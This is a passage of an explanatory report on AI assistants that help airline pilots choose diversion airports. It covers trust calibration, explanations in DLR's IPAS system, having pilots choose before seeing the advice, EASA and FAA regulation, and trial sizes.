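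With practice, people can correct for an AI's misleading confidence score. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, seeing only its confidence score. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after every judgement whether they had been correct.

| The AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
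|---|---|---|
| Roughly accurate | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

**log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence**

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how much weight they give the score. At the start *b* averaged 0.60, so people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65%. After each trial, the model adjusts both numbers in proportion to the person's error. In the reversed condition, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern. Their *w* ended near zero, which means they had stopped using the score but never worked out that it was reversed.

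Pilots don't fly enough diversions to get this kind of practice. The pilot who told the Munich researchers that he had flown four or five in twelve years would need at least 120 years to reach 50 at that rate. Developers therefore have to correct misleading scores before the software reaches the cockpit, or airlines have to provide the practice in a simulator.

Even a perfectly calibrated score wouldn't have solved the problem at Hanover, because it would have been calculated from the same table and so would also have left out the other traffic.

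### Explaining the advice

Another remedy is to show the pilot why the software rates one airport above another. DLR studies this with its Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS), a research demonstrator. *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) describes the emergency version. This version detects a technical fault, shows what the fault means for the flight and what an alternate airport must therefore offer, and then rates the airports. Coloured icons sum up distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations, and the pilot can open the figures behind them.

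*Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) proposes giving pilots small pieces of the calculation, rather than teaching them the algorithm, so that they can use their own knowledge to work out why an airport rates well. IPAS covers the facts, options and risks in FORDEC and leaves the decision to the crew. The crew can check a crosswind figure that comes with a source and a time. This is an advantage over asking a language model for its reasons, because a model can attach a sensible reason to a wrong step, as DeepSeek's did with the standby battery.

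Checking takes effort, however. Pilots whom DLR interviewed early in the project worried that interpreting the AI's results might demand too much of them.

Ternus tested a version of IPAS for normal flight, which monitors the route and destination and sends the crew messages. The AI for this version didn't exist yet, so Ternus prepared the messages by hand with experts' help. Eighteen pilots used the system in an Airbus simulator on two flights to Munich. On one, the crosswind rose above the airline's limit, and on the other, snow was likely to close both runways. Only nine of the pilots could open extra pages that gave the source of each message, the system's confidence in it and details of the airports.

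The explanations made almost no measurable difference to trust. On the first general question about trust, both groups averaged 3.67 after the first flight and 3.78 after the second. The only significant difference came after the second flight, when pilots with explanations were more likely to feel they had enough information to trust the system appropriately (3.78 against 2.67). The questionnaires contained about 40 questions on trust, so a single difference could easily be due to chance. But with nine pilots in each group, Ternus could also have missed a real effect.

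The pilots' comments were more favourable. Those who had explanations said they helped, and several of those without them asked where the information came from. But several pilots forgot that they could open the explanations and did so only when someone reminded them. Two pilots found the amount of text demanding. A busy pilot may therefore never open a hidden explanation, while an explanation that stays on the screen takes up attention.

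Six pilots asked to see how much room the surrounding airports had and where other aircraft were heading if they had to divert. The Munich assistant lacked this information when it recommended Hanover. Asking pilots what information a system is missing may improve its advice more than explaining the information it already uses.

Ternus did not measure how quickly or how well the pilots decided, and she does not mention giving them any deliberately wrong messages. Her study therefore can't show whether explanations help pilots catch mistakes. Higher trust wouldn't have shown this either, since an explanation that makes pilots trust bad advice does harm.

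IPAS belongs to LOKI, a four-year DLR project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that good performance alone doesn't create trust. Users also need clear information about what the AI can and can't do, suitable training and a gradual introduction of new functions. The only performance figure DLR gives is for air traffic control capacity, not pilots' decisions. In simulations, a human controller and a digital one together handled up to 25% more traffic than the present maximum for a sector.

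### Choosing before looking

Software could also hold back its recommendation until the pilot has named an airport, as several of the Munich pilots suggested. The experiments by Baker and Mastrianni and their colleagues, in which advice came a second late or after a summary of the data, support this approach. The results of the Munich pilots who had continuous support before a recommendation are weaker evidence for it.

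A proper test would randomly assign pilots to choose first or to see the advice first, and none of these researchers did that. Nizri and colleagues had their loan officers make a judgement before seeing the prediction, then let them revise it. But every participant in that task followed the same order, so the results can't be used to compare the two.

How long the first choice takes depends on how thorough it has to be. Naming an airport might take 15 seconds and barely reduce the area within reach, but working through the alternatives might take five minutes, which under a 40-minute limit would reduce that area by almost a quarter.

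Choosing first can also lead pilots to defend their choice against better advice. Suppose that crews who see the advice immediately decide well 97% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose that choosing first changes these figures to 95% and 70%. The two methods do equally well when the advice is right a share *r* of the time:

**0.97r + 0.50(1 − r) = 0.95r + 0.70(1 − r)**

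The break-even reliability is *r* ≈ 0.91. Below it, crews do better if they choose first. Above it, choosing first takes extra time and makes their decisions slightly worse on average, although it may still be worthwhile if the rare errors are dangerous. These figures are invented, but choosing first does become less useful as the software improves.

When a crew have only seconds, as with a TCAS command, they can't make their own choice before seeing the recommendation. For slower emergencies, they can choose during normal flight, as the pilots in the Munich interviews already do when they prepare an alternate. The recommendation then doesn't have to be delayed while the pilot chooses. But the crew may have prepared for a different emergency, as most of the Munich pilots had on the way to Hamburg.

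### Agreeing on the goal

An assistant may also give poor advice because it is pursuing the wrong goal. HAIKU, a European project that ran from 2022 to 2025, designed a diversion assistant to address this problem. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the crew and the software would share "operational intentions", broad statements of what the crew want to achieve. For example, a crew might put access to a hospital ahead of passengers' connections. The software would then search for a matching route or airport, and the two would negotiate until the crew were satisfied.

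The designers expect this to make decisions better and faster. A crew who state their priority early could save time because they don't have to reject a series of unsuitable airports, but they could lose time if they have to correct a misunderstanding in an emergency. DLR's EIAAA app has a simpler version of the same idea. It offers four modes, and a pilot who selects "Medical" states a priority in one step. Neither method would help with a fact that both the crew and the software have overlooked.

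dos Reis and colleagues wrote their account in 2024, in the middle of the project, so it contains expectations and no results. They were using a hazard analysis called STPA, which treats the crew and the software as controllers of one system and asks how each of their actions could become unsafe. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) presents another product of HAIKU, a list of 165 design requirements. Three of the project's teams, two of them working on cockpit assistants, tried the list and found it usable. That is evidence for the list as a design tool, not for the decisions of crews who use the assistants.

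The project's later documents include a second validation report and a report on the performance of the AI models. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists both but gives no results from either.

### Practice with a system that fails

Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators because they may never meet one in service, and they could practise failures of an assistant for the same reason. Four of the pilots in Ternus's study said experience would be especially important for their trust. One thought three good experiences would convince him that the system was very good, while two bad ones would make him question it.

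Three good experiences with an assistant are poor evidence that it is reliable. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, about 86% of pilots will see it succeed on their first three tries (0.95³). A pilot would need about 45 practice cases to have a 90% chance of seeing it fail at least once, so instructors would have to stage failures. If they staged one in every four sessions, pilots might conclude that the assistant was much worse than it is and reject good advice. Instructors would therefore also have to tell them the real failure rate.

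As of early December 2026, no experiment seems to have compared pilots who had practised with a failing diversion assistant to pilots who hadn't. The nearest evidence is indirect. Li and Steyvers's participants learned from rapid feedback, but they were not pilots and did not have to fly an aircraft during the task. The West Point cadets may have resisted wrong advice because they were skilled at the task rather than because of training.

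Pilots who come to trust an automated system in easy conditions may not trust it in hard ones. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) is a case study of test pilots working with a system that could fly the aircraft itself. In cruise, the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the pilots, and their trust in it grew slowly as they watched. But some tests required deliberate oscillations to measure how the aircraft responded. The pilots accepted larger and faster oscillations when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the system flew it, even though they knew the system had finer control.

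Those pilots trusted the system too little in the harder task, but users of a diversion assistant could trust it too much. Ternus argues that pilots who use IPAS on ordinary flights will learn what it can do. That is probably true for ordinary flights, but the uneven scores in AeroCopilotBench suggest that pilots would need to practice using the assistant in each kind of emergency it is meant for.

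Training pilots to check can take up time in an emergency. Pilots who have learned to check will check more, sometimes at the wrong moment, as some of Landman's pilots did. Instructors would have to teach pilots when to skip the check as well as how to do it.

### What regulators ask for

In Europe, EASA classes AI by how much authority it takes from the person using it. In the scheme that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, there are four levels:

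| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

EASA also divides the upper three levels. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, an assistant at level 2B can take the initiative and negotiate with the crew, while at level 3B nobody can intervene.

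By these definitions, a filtered table, a ranked list and a single recommended airport all seem to belong to Level 1, because the pilot makes the choice in each case. The Munich experiment gives some reason to think that the three formats affect pilots' choices differently. EASA partly allows for this by asking for more evidence when the risk is greater or people rely more heavily on the system.

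EASA wants users to have the information they need to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and output, with as much explanation as the situation calls for. It also asks for a workable human role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system and recover. It acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The questions it suggests for developers include whether tests cover abnormal conditions and whether the human's assigned role is realistic in those conditions.

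Existing software standards don't cover all of this. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that engineers develop conventional software from written requirements, whereas a learned model depends on its data. EASA proposed its first rules on AI in November 2025 to fill this gap. The rules were still unfinished on 10 September, when Ryan (2026) reported on them in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The public had until March to comment, and EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

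EASA has been applying its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions. In June it published a draft that extends this guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is somewhere else or not involved (EASA, 2026).

It is less clear whether the rules allow conversational assistants. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* interprets the European Union's AI Act as ruling out large language models in safety-critical systems because they invent answers. That reading may be too strong. EASA describes the Act as a risk-based framework and put language models on the programme of its September 2026 AI conference.

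The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to introduce AI more gradually, under existing aviation rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety also separates systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. EASA's proposal, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, instead creates new requirements that apply to any technology. The two agencies are trying to coordinate. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that their leaders will regularly review work on certification and flight deck automation.

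Neither agency appears to require proof that pilots make better decisions with an assistant than without one. EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably, and expects the proposed rules to "maintain the current level of safety" while bringing innovation and efficiency. American and European certification rules for large aircraft require that a trained crew can work safely with the installed equipment, that their workload is manageable, and that the equipment helps them manage their own errors as far as practicable. An assistant could meet all these conditions without improving decisions. However, if a developer declared that the system's intended function was to improve diversion decisions, EASA would seem to require evidence that it does so.

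There is a reasonable case for this lower standard. An assistant that saves work without making decisions worse is worth having, and proving even that much takes a large trial. Suppose crews choose badly 10% of the time without the assistant, and the regulator wants to rule out an increase of five percentage points. With a 5% risk of passing a harmful assistant and an 80% chance of passing a harmless one, each group must make about

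**2 × 6.2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 450 decisions**

The trial would need 900 decisions in total. The JARVIS trial, in which 21 pilots flew three situations twice, produced at most 126 flights. Forty-five pilots making 20 decisions each would reach 900, though the trial would need somewhat more pilots because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Regulators could reasonably ask for a trial of that size, with some wrong advice included, before airlines relied on a recommendation in emergencies.

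### Matching support to the time available

Some of these remedies are practical only when the crew have minutes to spare. If a pilot takes 15 seconds to name an airport, 10 to read a ranked list and 60 to check the leading options, the whole process takes 85 seconds. The table compares that total with the time the crew have before they must commit. The medical case is the flight directly away from Frankfurt, and the half hour for a closed destination is an assumption.

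A command makes sense only where engineers have thoroughly tested the rule behind it. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong commands about ice were particularly harmful, so a shortage of time alone doesn't justify a command. The case for early hints is that they leave the crew better prepared, though *Beyond Recommendations* had too few pilots to show that hints lead to fewer errors than recommendations.

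| Situation | Time to commit | Share taken by 85 seconds of choosing and checking | Support that fits | What the crew do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | about 5 seconds | does not fit | command | follow it at once |
| Loss of both engines at low altitude | about 16 seconds in Atkins's calculation for Flight 1549 | does not fit | command if thoroughly tested; otherwise show which runways are within reach | fly the aircraft and choose from what they can see |
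| Heart attack on board | 7.5 minutes | 19% | ranked options | name an airport, then open the list and check the leading options |
| Destination closed | 30 minutes | 5% | early hints, then ranked options on request | complete FORDEC and ask what the list leaves out, such as other traffic |
| Normal cruise | no deadline | not applicable | early hints | keep an alternate in mind for each kind of emergency |
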